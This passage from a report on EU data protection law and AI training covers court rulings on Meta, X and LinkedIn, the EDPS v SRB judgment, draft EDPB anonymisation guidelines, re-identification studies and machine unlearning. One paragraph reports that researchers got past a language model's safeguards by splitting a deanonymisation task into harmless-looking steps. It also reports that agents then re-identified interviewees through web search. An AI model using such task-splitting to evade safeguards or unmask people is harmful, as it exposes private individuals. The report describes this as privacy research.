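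For these posts, the court found that Meta's interests outweighed those of users, mainly because users could opt out. They could object, make all their Facebook posts non-public with a single setting, or make their Instagram account private, and they had about six weeks to do so before the training began. The consumer organisation reported cases in which the objection form had not worked, but Meta supplied a sworn statement that it generally did, and the court found the form simple enough for an average user. The court also gave great weight to Meta's interest in the training, citing the EU's stated aim of becoming a world leader in safe and ethical AI.

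An earlier CJEU judgment weighs against the Cologne court's decision. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU doubted that improving a product could outweigh users' interests when the processing was large-scale, had a significant impact on users and was not something they could reasonably expect. That case concerned tracking people across other websites and apps to personalise advertising, which is more intrusive than using posts anyone can read. The Cologne court could therefore reach a different result, but given its own finding on users' expectations, its decision depends heavily on their ability to opt out.

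The third group was information about people mentioned in other users' posts. The court acknowledged that these people could not prevent the training if the account holder did nothing. It still ruled for Meta, mainly because it considered the risk to them small. The posts were already public and could be found through search engines, Meta removed some identifying details, and something that appears only once in a huge dataset will probably not reappear in the model's answers.

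The experiments described earlier support the last point for a remark made once, but less so for an accident or divorce that many people discussed, even in different words. The court recognised that models can memorise personal data and that removing it afterwards is difficult. Meta promised at the hearing not to train on such data again, and the court expected the information to fade from the model. That may happen in a model that Meta keeps training, but not in copies that people have already downloaded.

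The court did not weigh later harms such as disinformation, since people could bring separate claims about them. This makes training easier to justify than if a court also had to judge the finished product. But a judge ruling before training starts can hardly know how people will use the model.

### Special category data

Meta's dataset was certain to include information about health, religion and politics. Under the CJEU's 2023 ruling, if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them, Article 9 prohibits processing the whole dataset unless an exception applies. This is true even if the dataset contains only one sensitive item and the company was not looking for it.

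The Cologne court held that users who wrote about their own illness in a public post had "manifestly made public" that information, so Meta could use it. It accepted that this exception does not cover what users wrote about other people.

To avoid prohibiting the training altogether, the Cologne court relied on a 2019 CJEU ruling about search engines. The CJEU had held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to search engines, but that operators have to act only after someone asks them to remove a result. The Cologne court reasoned that AI training was similar as long as the developer was not seeking out sensitive data. Meta would have to act only once the person named in a post asked it to remove their data from the post or the training dataset.

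The judges justified this reading by arguing that applying Article 9 literally would make large-scale training impossible in the EU, because a large dataset will always contain some sensitive data, nobody can fully anonymise it, and developers often cannot get consent from everyone mentioned in it. They said the legislators who wrote the EU's AI Act could not have intended that, since the legislators knew that developers trained on vast amounts of scraped text and did not prohibit it.

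This is the weakest part of the judgment. A search engine links to pages that others have published, and it can drop a link when someone complains. Meta chose a new use for posts on its own platforms, and it cannot remove a post from a trained model so easily. The argument from the AI Act is also doubtful because, as the court noted, that law leaves the GDPR's requirements in place. The legislators could equally have been silent because they expected developers to comply with Article 9. The court said the question might have to go to the CJEU in full proceedings.

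The consumer organisation also relied on the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services. The court held that putting partly de-identified posts from Facebook and Instagram into one dataset was not "combining" them, because Meta did not link posts by the same person. The court acknowledged that some German scholars disagree.

### After the ruling

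Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that Meta has been training on public user data since 27 May 2025. That day the Hamburg Commissioner dropped his urgent procedure, saying that a measure for Germany alone was not the right way to resolve differences between European authorities. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig rejected an application by SOMI, a Dutch foundation, against the training because the case was not urgent. The ruling therefore adds little to the Cologne court's reasoning on the law.

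Lawyers largely agreed about the immediate result. Freshfields (2025), a law firm, called the Cologne decision convincing. Loschelder (2025), another law firm, says the decision cannot be appealed further, but ADVANT Beiten's *Datenschutz Ticker Mai 2025* (2025) notes that the parties can still bring full proceedings. A court would then have to decide on full evidence whether Meta's safeguards work, and it could ask the CJEU about special category data.

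### X and LinkedIn

In 2024, X, formerly Twitter, began training its chatbot Grok on European users' public posts and dealt with the regulator's objections afterwards. The setting that allowed this was on by default, and X added an opt-out only later. According to Kelly and O'Shea, X cited legitimate interest and a privacy policy from September 2023, but complainants said the policy did not make clear that X would use their posts this way.

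X had been discussing Grok with the DPC and had shown it a risk assessment and a legitimate-interest assessment. In August 2024, the IAPP reports, the DPC went to the Irish High Court to stop the processing, the first time it had used this power. X undertook not to train Grok on public posts it had collected from European users between 7 May and 1 August 2024. The case ended in September, when X made the undertaking permanent. The undertaking did not cover later posts, which X could still use if the users had not opted out.

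The 2024 court case ended without a ruling on legitimate interest. In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok. Unlike that case, an inquiry can lead to a formal finding and a fine.

LinkedIn told the DPC about its plans in March 2025, eight months before it intended to start. In November, the DPC (2025) reported that LinkedIn had agreed to use fewer kinds of data, from a shorter period than it had first proposed. LinkedIn had also improved its measures to exclude under-18s' data, and added filters for potentially sensitive information on certain pages and groups, including content about trade unions. Members could opt out with a switch in their settings or through a form.

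| | Data used | Data left out | How people could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Adults' public posts, comments and images, old and new | Private posts, under-18s' accounts, posts of users who objected | Form in the apps, or making posts private |
| X | European users' public posts from outside the period in the undertaking | Public posts collected from 7 May to 1 August 2024, posts of users who opted out | A setting, added after X had begun |
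| LinkedIn | Members' data, reduced in kind and period | Under-18s' data, some sensitive pages and groups, data of members who opted out | A switch in the settings, or a form |

Meta and LinkedIn could make these changes without deleting a trained model because they had consulted the DPC before they started training. The regulator had more influence then than it would have had a year later, when removing the posts might have meant retraining. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this kind of supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. The supervision is meant to influence products before they launch.

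The drawback is the lack of a ruling. The DPC said it "has not approved, or found compliant" LinkedIn's training, only that its concerns did not call for further action at the time. Users have no decision to challenge, and LinkedIn has no assurance that a court will agree with the DPC. In April 2026, an Irish commissioner confirmed that the DPC can review whether AI companies apply the balancing test correctly (Newman, 2026, *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*). The proposed Article 88c of the GDPR would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interest for AI training. Max Schrems of noyb attacks this change in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026).

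### Private messages

The DPC has taken a much firmer position on private communications. Some companies now offer AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user and can connect to the user's email or messages. Several had planned to train their models on data that the agents extracted from private messages. On 4 December 2026 the DPC (2026) announced that these companies had promised not to do so. It called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and said that it does not comply with the GDPR.

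This is the regulator's stated view rather than a formal decision against a company, but under it an opt-out would not be enough. Someone who connects an agent to their inbox gives it access to messages from friends, patients or clients. Those people wrote privately to one person, and they cannot object to the agent because they have probably never heard of it. The DPC also said that companies may not train on special category data unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Several companies promised the DPC that they would not use such data, and it was still negotiating over this and other issues.

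### People named in other people's posts

Suppose Mia Müller has no Facebook account, and her cousin writes in a public post that she is recovering from an operation. Mia did not choose to publish this, but Meta includes the post in its training dataset unless her cousin objects to AI training or makes the post private. Opening her own account would not help Mia, because her objection would cover only her own posts.

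People who appear in a post have less protection if it is on the page of a school, club or company than if it is on an individual's account. The Cologne court noted that such institutions could not object to the training, though they could make their posts non-public. A school's public photos of a child may therefore be in the training data even if the child's parents keep their own accounts private. Meta excludes the accounts of under-18s, but this does not cover what adults and schools post about children.

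Mia has legal rights against Meta as well as against her cousin. She can object under Article 21 or ask for erasure, and the Cologne court's interpretation of Article 9 depends on her being able to do so. But she first has to know that the post exists, find it and show that it is about her, ideally before training begins. People with the least connection to a platform are the least likely to manage this, because the platform's notifications go to its users.

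An opt-out is thus a reasonable safeguard for account holders who read the notice, but a poor one for other people who appear in their posts. The Cologne court did not really claim otherwise, and allowed the use of third parties' data because it thought the danger to them was small. That judgment depends on how much the model memorises and how well Meta removes identifying details, neither of which outsiders can easily check. Meta's report to the DPC was meant to assess the safeguards, so its results matter more to Mia than the design of the objection form.

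Safeguards that apply to the text rather than the account would help Mia more. If Meta replaced the names of private individuals in every post, as the EDPB suggests, her name would disappear even if her cousin never read his notifications. The model would lose little, because it can learn how people write about operations without the patients' names. Removing names is not always enough, since a post about the only midwife in a village still identifies her, so a company can also leave out whole sources or subjects. LinkedIn's filter for trade union content, if it works, protects both a member who never opened the settings and the colleague without an account whose dismissal the group is discussing.

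## Pseudonymised and anonymised datasets: the 2025 ruling and the 2026 draft guidelines

Removing names from posts and chats reduces the risk to the people in them. If it also makes the text anonymous, a company can train on it without a legitimate interest or any other legal ground under the GDPR. For years it was unclear whether coded data were anonymous for a recipient without the key, since both the objective and the relative camp could cite *Breyer*. On 4 September 2025 the CJEU sided with the relative camp in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*), a case about comments from people who had invested in a failed Spanish bank.

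### The comments Deloitte received

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. In June 2017 it took charge of Banco Popular Español, wrote down or converted the bank's shares and other capital instruments, and arranged its sale. It asked the consultancy Deloitte to assess whether shareholders and creditors would have done better in ordinary insolvency proceedings. In 2018 the SRB invited those shareholders and creditors to comment on Deloitte's valuation and on its own preliminary decision about compensation.

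To take part, people had to prove who they were and what they had owned. They then answered seven questions in an online form. Each comment received a random 33-digit code so that the SRB could later prove it had considered every one. The 2,855 participants submitted 23,822 comments, most of them duplicates. The SRB filtered and sorted them, and in June 2019 it gave Deloitte the 1,104 that concerned the valuation. Deloitte saw the comments and their codes, but only the SRB had the database that linked a code to a person.

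Some participants complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, because the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. In 2020 the EDPS agreed that the SRB had failed in its duty to inform them. The SRB replied that it had given Deloitte no personal data. In April 2023 the General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, sided with the SRB. It held that the EDPS should have examined the content, purpose or effect of the comments before concluding that they related to anyone, and should have considered whether Deloitte had any means of identifying who wrote them. The EDPS appealed with the EDPB's support, while the European Commission supported the SRB.

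The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions. That regulation's definition of personal data is essentially identical to the GDPR's, and the CJEU interprets the two the same way.

### Three holdings

The CJEU held that a personal opinion relates to the person who expresses it. Because an opinion expresses that person's thinking, an authority doesn't also need to examine its purpose or effect. The Court had already treated the examiner's comments in *Nowak* this way. A product review on a forum therefore relates to its author as well as to the product, and whether it is the author's personal data depends on whether someone can identify them.

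On identifiability, the EDPS had argued that the comments were personal data for everyone because the SRB could identify the people who wrote them. In its oral pleading, the EDPS (2025) said this would be true even if Deloitte had no possible access to the key. The CJEU disagreed that the existence of a key makes pseudonymised data personal for everyone, although it does prevent the data from being anonymous for everyone. If a key made the data personal for everyone, there would be no point in examining which means of identification are reasonably likely to be used.

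The comments therefore remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key, but might not be personal data for Deloitte. For that, the Court required that Deloitte be unable to undo the SRB's protective measures while the comments were under its control, and unable to identify the authors in any other way, such as by cross-checking the comments with other information.

The Court drew on several earlier judgments. *OC v Commission* (2024) concerned an EU body's press release about a person it did not name. The body knew who the person was, but the Court had asked whether readers could identify them using the internet. In *IAB Europe* (2024), an advertising association had designed a code that recorded whether internet users consented to tracking. The association could require its members to supply the information that linked a code to a user, so the codes were personal data for the association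 too. The EDPS had cited this judgment in support of its own view, but the Court treated it as another case like *Breyer*, in which the holder itself had a legal way to obtain the missing information.

The CJEU drew on *Scania*, its 2023 judgment on vehicle identification numbers, to answer the objection that companies could escape the GDPR by passing on coded data. In that case, if the repairers could identify people from the numbers, the numbers were personal data for the manufacturer too. The Court concluded that coded data are personal whenever one cannot rule out that the next recipient has reasonable means of identifying people. The data are then personal for both the transfer and the recipient's later use of them, even if they were anonymous for the company passing them on.

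The EDPS nevertheless won the appeal because the duty to inform applies when data is collected. The controller must then say who will receive the data, so that people can decide whether to provide it. When the SRB collected the comments, it could identify every participant, so whether Deloitte could identify them months later made no difference. The CJEU sent the case back to the General Court to consider the SRB's remaining argument, about the right to good administration.

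Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, calls the judgment a Pyrrhic victory for the EDPS, which won the appeal even though the Court rejected its argument about pseudonymised data. Chiara also notes that the Court set no standard for the technical measures a company has to take. The Court also did not decide whether Deloitte could actually have identified anyone.

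For these reasons the ruling is less useful to buyers of data than it may seem. In *Between Nuance and Caution* (2025), Stalla-Bourdillon warns against arguing that pseudonymised data are always anonymous for an independent recipient. The company claiming anonymity apparently has to show that identification can reasonably be ruled out. Stalla-Bourdillon also points out that the Court considered only the recipient the SRB had in mind, not someone who might obtain the comments without permission, and that it did not address the EDPS's argument that Deloitte was merely a processor, working on the SRB's behalf.

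### The EDPB's draft test

The EDPB (2026) held an event to ask companies, campaigners, lawyers and academics how it should apply the ruling. On 7 July 2026 it adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which update the Article 29 Working Party's 2014 opinion. The public could comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

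The EDPB now accepts that the same data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another, but it interprets identification broadly, as distinguishing someone from other people in a given context so that they can be treated differently. An advertising company that recognises the same visitor on several websites and chooses advertisements accordingly has identified the visitor, even without knowing their name.

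Unlike Stalla-Bourdillon's reading of *Breyer*, the draft gives little weight to a holder's lack of interest in identifying anyone. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and a company may identify someone by accident. The EDPB does weigh what the identified data would be worth to the holder against the cost and risk of identifying people.

Companies can apply the draft test in two ways. Under the contextual approach, a company considers each party that might obtain the data and what that party could do with it. Depending on the circumstances, these parties can include a disloyal employee, an investigative journalist or a criminal. This approach is the full legal standard, but a company that overlooks a way one of these parties could identify people may wrongly conclude that its data are anonymous.

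Under the simplified approach, a company ignores the differences between parties and asks whether anyone could identify a person if they had the data and whatever other information would help. This is easier and more cautious, but the company may treat data as personal when the law does not require it, so others cannot use this approach to prove that the company broke the law. The EDPB suggests combining the two approaches, for instance by starting with the simplified one and examining the context only if that reveals a possible method of identification.

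Both approaches use refined versions of the three criteria from 2014:

- No Record Isolation: the data contain no combination of attributes that is unique to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a person's record with information about the same person from elsewhere.
- No Inference: nobody can draw a conclusion from the data that is both specific and meaningful. It is specific if it concerns a single identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the data, and does not follow from general knowledge or facts about the population.

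Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. If they fail one, the company has to investigate further, because a unique record does not always reveal whose it is.

Totals and averages can fail the third criterion too. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers, and that the five in one team cost €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

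The EDPB proposes testing whether a conclusion about a person relies on their data by comparing two outputs of the same anonymisation process, one from the original dataset and one from the dataset without that person's records. If someone can draw the same conclusion about the person from both outputs, it does not come from that person's data. For example, the statement that green is a popular colour may lead someone to guess that Connor likes green, but that does not make the statement Connor's personal data.

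The EDPB expressly applies this criterion to AI models, which helps with the problem of correct guesses in its 2024 opinion. Under the 2026 draft, a correctly guessed email address would not count against a model's anonymity if a model trained without the person's data could guess it equally well. This comparison is expensive because it requires training a second model. When that is impractical, a company may instead show that the guess could have come from general knowledge.

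### Contractors, resale, contracts and mixed data

AI developers often send text to other firms for cleaning or labelling. If a contractor works on a developer's behalf, the EDPB judges the data from the developer's perspective. Chats that the developer can link to its users' accounts are therefore also personal data for a labelling firm that sees only codes. This rule gives a general answer to the question about processors that the CJEU left open, and it prevents companies from avoiding the GDPR by outsourcing the work. If a hospital gives coded patient records to an independent research institute, the institute decides for itself what to do with them. The EDPB therefore considers the institute's own means of identifying patients when judging whether the records are personal data for the institute.

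The EDPB also adopts the Court's reasoning about later recipients. If a holder is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who may be able to identify people, the data are personal for that transfer and for the recipient's use of them, and indirectly become personal for the holder too. A data broker that cannot identify anyone in a dataset therefore has to consider whether its customers could.

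Sellers commonly ask buyers to promise not to identify anyone. Under *Breyer*, a legal prohibition can rule out a means of identification, but the EDPB does not treat such a promise as that kind of prohibition. The parties can amend a contract or ignore it, so it can only supplement technical protection. Even a statutory ban may not be enough if there is evidence that people break it, for example because nobody enforces it.

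The rule on mixed datasets is probably the hardest for a large corpus to satisfy. Anonymisation must make the likelihood of identification insignificant for every person in the dataset, though the level of protection can vary between people. If some people remain identifiable, the whole dataset counts as personal data unless the holder treats the anonymous and personal parts separately.

### Why free text resists anonymisation

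A table of ages and postcodes has fixed columns, and a company can make each one less precise. But people may mention anything in a conversation, and details that are harmless on their own can identify someone in combination. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) argues that removing names from interview transcripts cannot solve this problem, because the identifying combinations remain.

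On 4 December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people used AI at work, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. A language model with web search matched six of these interviews to specific publications. Some of these publications were single-author dissertations, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Splitting the task into harmless-looking steps got around the model's safeguards.

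Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". This may answer the complaint about consent, but it also means the company did not claim the interviews were anonymous. Li points out that the interviewer had assured participants in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

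In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) later extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants, so they could not tell how many they had missed. They therefore had a language model write 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. They removed names and other direct identifiers from the interviews, then instructed AI agents to identify the real people, with up to ten web searches per person.

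The five best configurations identified between 47% and 48%. Three openly available models identified 15% to 28% from their training alone, without searching the web. Wen and Li also tested several defences on a sample of interviews that the agents could identify. After they masked all named entities, such as people, places and organisations, at least one agent still identified 85.3% of the sample. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the average accuracy, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

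The artificial interviews overstate the risk for most people because each was built from its subject's public profile. The 3.4% figure is a better guide to the risk in real interviews, though it is a minimum. An interview about someone's career also reveals more than most forum posts or complaints about late deliveries.

Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a method that guesses right for one person does not identify anyone if its user cannot tell which guess is right. The agents in these experiments could often tell which of their guesses were right. When Wen and Li counted only the answers that a model had marked as high-confidence, the share of correct answers from the six strongest configurations rose from 18–45% to 89–97%.

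The EDPB expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of identifying people, and recommends that holders periodically reassess their anonymised data. If people become identifiable, the data are personal again and the holder is responsible for any further use.

### Ten million support chats

Suppose an internet provider sells an AI company ten million chats between its customers and support staff. The provider has replaced each customer's name with a code and keeps the key. The AI company wants to train a model on the chats for its own purposes.

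| Holder | How it could identify customers | Status of the chats |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | With the key | Personal data |
| The AI company, before release | From details in the text, with web search | Personal data as a whole, unless it separates the identifiable chats |
| The AI company, after releasing a model that can repeat chats | Through what the model's users know or can find out | Personal data, unless the overall likelihood of identification is insignificant |

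For the provider, the sale is a use of personal data that needs a legal ground. Under *EDPS v SRB*, the provider must also inform customers of who will receive their data, even if the chats are anonymous for the buyer. If the provider decides to sell chats it has already collected, Article 13(3) of the GDPR requires it to inform customers before it uses their data for this new purpose.

The AI company is not working for the provider, so its own means of identification count. It has no key, but one customer names her village and writes that the connection at her bakery has been down since the flood. A web search may be enough to find her. Even at a hundredth of the rate that Wen and Li found in Anthropic's interviews, the company could identify people in about 3,400 chats. Under the rule on mixed datasets, all ten million chats would then count as personal data.

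The codes can make this worse. If a customer has the same code in every chat, the EDPB regards those chats as one record. The first may mention a village, the second a trade and the third a hospital appointment. Using a new code for each chat would prevent the buyer from linking them by code, and a model that only has to learn how support conversations work would lose little.

The AI company buying the chats cannot rely on the provider's assurance that they are anonymous. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over supposedly anonymised data that were not anonymous. The AI company could look for identifiable chats itself, then remove or rewrite them. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* describes a similar method, in which an AI agent finds the identifying details and another step rewrites them.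 If this worked for every customer, the remaining chats could be anonymous for the AI company, but it would still need a legal ground for the cleaning.

Suppose the cleaning has worked and the company releases a model that can repeat some chats word for word. The company still cannot identify the customers, but a customer's colleague may recognise a story about a broken router and a divorce. By the reasoning in *Scania* and *EDPS v SRB*, the repeated chats are then personal data for users who can identify the customer, and indirectly for the company.

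The outcome depends on how likely a user is to extract a chat and recognise the person in it, so a model with downloadable weights is again harder to defend than a chatbot that limits each user's attempts. The EDPB also expects a holder to consider likely transfers from the moment it receives the data. A company that plans to publish its model therefore can't treat the chats as anonymous during training and assess the risk only at release.

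### Too lax or too strict?

The EDPB had opposed the relative approach in court, warning that companies could share, publish and export pseudonymised data without restriction if the data stopped being personal once they left the controller. According to *Context Is Not a Loophole*, a blog post on the draft guidelines, noyb has argued that *EDPS v SRB* depended on its particular facts, that other CJEU judgments point the other way, and that there is "very little room" to exempt pseudonymised data from the GDPR.

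noyb is right that the Court never found the comments to be anonymous for Deloitte. But the Court stated the principle in general terms and based it on the definition of personal data, so it is hard to confine to one bank's creditors.

*Context Is Not a Loophole* defends the contextual approach against the charge that it lets companies launder data. Its main answer is that, under the rule on processors, a company gains nothing by handing coded data to a contractor. It also argues that an overly wide definition can harm privacy, because companies have less reason to anonymise data if doing so brings no legal benefit, and may keep working with the full records. The same blog's *Anonymisation After SRB* welcomes the EDPB's change of approach but finds the draft too burdensome in practice.

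The argument about incentives is persuasive for statistics and simple tables, which a company can test against the three criteria at reasonable cost. It is weaker for chats and forum posts, where the burden comes largely from the text itself, as the experiments with masked names show. The rule on processors also does not help customers when the buyer really is independent. If the chats are anonymous for the AI company, customers cannot ask it for a copy of them or to erase them, and have rights only against the provider that sold the chats.

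### The letter on Google's search data

The Digital Markets Act requires Google to share data about searches and clicks with competing search engines, after anonymising searchers' personal data. Eligible competitors include AI chatbots with search functions. On 5 May 2026, two months before the draft guidelines, the EDPB advised the European Commission on the proposed safeguards for this data in a letter from its chair (Talus, 2026).

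In its letter on Google search data, the EDPB accepted that contractual and organisational measures could supplement technical ones if a binding Commission act required Google to impose them and the overall risk of identification was still insignificant. Peter Craddock, a lawyer in Brussels, called the letter "a careful yet awkward attempt to comfort the Commission" (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*). He argues that the EDPB allowed the Commission a looser standard than it set for everyone else in July.

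The two documents conflict less over contracts than Craddock suggests. In both, contractual terms can only supplement technical measures. The contracts with Google's competitors would also rest on a binding legal act, which the parties cannot change by agreement. Talus added that the same safeguards might not be sufficient elsewhere, so the buyer of the support chats could not assume that copying them would be enough.

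Craddock also questions whose data Google has to anonymise. The EDPB said Google has to anonymise only the data of the person searching, although people often search for somebody else by name. This seems at odds with the July draft, under which a dataset is anonymous only if nobody in it is identifiable. But the EDPB did not exempt those other people's data from the GDPR. Google and its competitors remain responsible for it as controllers, so the dataset can be anonymised for the purposes of the Digital Markets Act and still contain personal data.

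The Commission adopted its final decision on 16 July. According to Rijo, it included some of the EDPB's requests, such as deleting the times of searches. Published accounts do not mention the random noise that the EDPB had suggested adding to the click data. The EDPB had also asked whether the recipients could train AI models on the data. If a chatbot company trained a model on it, a search for a named neighbour's illness would still be the neighbour's personal data, even if nobody could find out who had typed it.

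## Erasure, objection and machine unlearning

If a post or chat is personal data when a company trains on it, the people in it can object to its use or ask the company to erase it. Once the company has found the text, it can fairly easily delete it from its corpus, but a model already trained on the text has no entry to delete. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since about 2015 under the name machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

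### What people can demand

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can have their personal data erased only if one of the grounds listed in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* applies. The important ones for AI training are that the person has withdrawn consent, that the company no longer needs the data, that it processed the data unlawfully, or that the person has objected under Article 21 and the company has no overriding grounds to continue.

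When a company relies on legitimate interest, objecting to the processing is usually easier than claiming that it was unlawful. After an objection, the company must justify continuing, whereas someone who claims that the processing was unlawful may have to challenge the legal basis of the whole training run.

The company normally has a month to respond, or three if the request is complex. Article 17 has several exceptions, including for freedom of expression and some scientific research, but none for the cost of erasure.

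Article 11 helps companies that cannot tell whose data they hold. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights*, guidance from the French data protection authority (CNIL), applies this to training. A company that cannot identify the people in its training data doesn't have to keep the data just to answer their requests. Similarly, a company that blurs the faces in a collection of photographs doesn't have to keep the originals just so that people can exercise their rights later.

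This exemption is weaker for text than for blurred photographs, because people can supply the missing details. The gardener tuinfluiter58 could send the company the username, the address of the forum thread and the sentence about the secateurs, and the company could search its corpus for them. People who don't know which of their posts the company has would find this harder. Article 12(2) also lets a company refuse an objection if it shows that it cannot identify the person, although Article 11 does not mention the right to object.

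According to the law firm Hunton, the CNIL holds that people's rights cover the model as well as the training data, unless the model is anonymous under the EDPB's test. *CNIL’s Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*, a summary of the guidance, adds that a company may be able to find out what its model has learned about someone by testing it and simulating attacks. The company also has to check that the information does not come from a database connected to the chatbot, for which another company may be responsible.

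### When the training itself was unlawful

One person's request concerns only that person's data, but if a company had no legal ground for the training, the problem affects everyone whose data is in the corpus. The last part of the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 considers what should happen to the model in that case.

If the model retains personal data and the same company keeps using the model, the unlawful training counts against the company when it relies on legitimate interest for the later use, because people may face greater risks and may not expect that use. If an authority orders the company to delete the unlawfully processed data, the company cannot keep processing that data in the model.

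If another company deploys the model, it has to check how the developer obtained the data. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must declare that they comply with data protection law, but the EDPB warns that such a declaration is not conclusive.

If the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it, the unlawful training does not make it unlawful to run the model or to use what people later type into the chatbot. National law may be stricter. The EDPB points to an Italian provision that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection rules.

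An authority can order the deletion of data or a model even if nobody has requested it. To decide whether the order is proportionate, it may consider the risks to people, the gravity of the infringement, the amount of data, and whether deletion is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider whether the company could correct the infringement by retraining the model.

Cost therefore matters for these orders, although Article 17 has no exception for it. This favours the developers of the largest models, which cost the most to retrain and tended to memorise more in the extraction experiments.

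### Deletion orders in the United States

Since 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has ordered companies to delete algorithms. The first was Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data for political campaigns. According to the law firm Locke Lord (2024), the company had to delete the data and "any algorithms or equations" that originated even partly from them.

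In 2021 the FTC gave the photo app Everalbum 90 days to delete any models it had developed with illegally collected user data. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that the company, by then called Paravision, confirmed in January 2022 that it had done so. The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a statement describing the order as "an important course correction", because the FTC had previously let violators keep such technology. According to CyberScoop, later orders covered a diet app for children and Amazon's Ring security cameras. Another covered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

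The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) describes a more recent example. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, without telling the users. The FTC announced a settlement with OkCupid and its parent company on 30 March 2026. Clarifai was not accused of wrongdoing, but in April it told the FTC that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them.

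EPIC, an American privacy organisation, says the reason for such orders is that a company should not profit from models built with illegally obtained data. On this reasoning, it does not matter whether a photo can be recovered from the model. European law also lets authorities order a model's deletion, but it is unclear whether they could do so if the model contained no personal data.

None of these American cases involved a large language model. A company can rebuild a facial recognition model from lawfully obtained photos, but deleting a language model because of one unlawful source would also destroy what it had learned from every other source.

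### Retraining, in whole or in part

Researchers need a comparison model to say whether a model has forgotten something. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match a model retrained without the data to be removed, which they call the forget set. Because training involves chance, two runs on the same data produce different models, so the definition compares probabilities. Unlearning is exact if it produces every possible model with the same probability as retraining from scratch without the forget set.

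One common version of approximate unlearning allows a small difference. For every set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier with one method than with the other.

This definition does not match the right to erasure. Exact unlearning would remove any Dutch grammar the model learned from the post about secateurs, although that grammar is not the gardener's personal data. But the retrained model could still output the gardener's diagnosis if a club newsletter that mentioned it stayed in the corpus.

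The definition fits the FTC's reasoning better. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained without authorisation on a dataset of mathematical reasoning. The model might stop answering the questions in that dataset but still be better at mathematics from having trained on it, so the company would keep the benefit.

The most reliable way to remove data from a model is to delete it from the corpus and train a new model from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is often prohibitively expensive for large models. To remove two sentences from a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a company would have to train on nearly all 15 trillion again. It can save money by collecting requests and retraining once for all of them, but people then have to wait for their data to be removed.

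The company also has to find the data, but a corpus is not usually organised by person, and it is not always clear which data a request covers. Bogen and colleagues ask whether someone who wants their photos removed can also have family photos deleted, or pictures in which they appear in the background. Quoted forum posts raise the same problem.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which reduces the computation needed to remove data from a model. The developer divides the corpus into separate shards, trains a model on each, and combines the models' outputs, for example by majority vote. With 20 equal shards, deleting one passage means retraining one model on one twentieth of the corpus. The developer can also train each model on its shard in slices, saving a copy before each new slice, and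 then retrain only from the copy saved before the slice that contained the passage.

Sharding saves less retraining as deletion requests accumulate. If k deleted passages are spread at random over 20 shards, the expected share of shards to retrain is 1 − (19/20)^k.

| Deleted passages in one batch | Expected share of the corpus to retrain on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

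This agrees with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding saves time only below about three requests per shard. One person's request can also affect several shards. If the gardener's post, a reply quoting it and a copy from a mirror site are in three different shards, the company has to retrain on 15% of the corpus.

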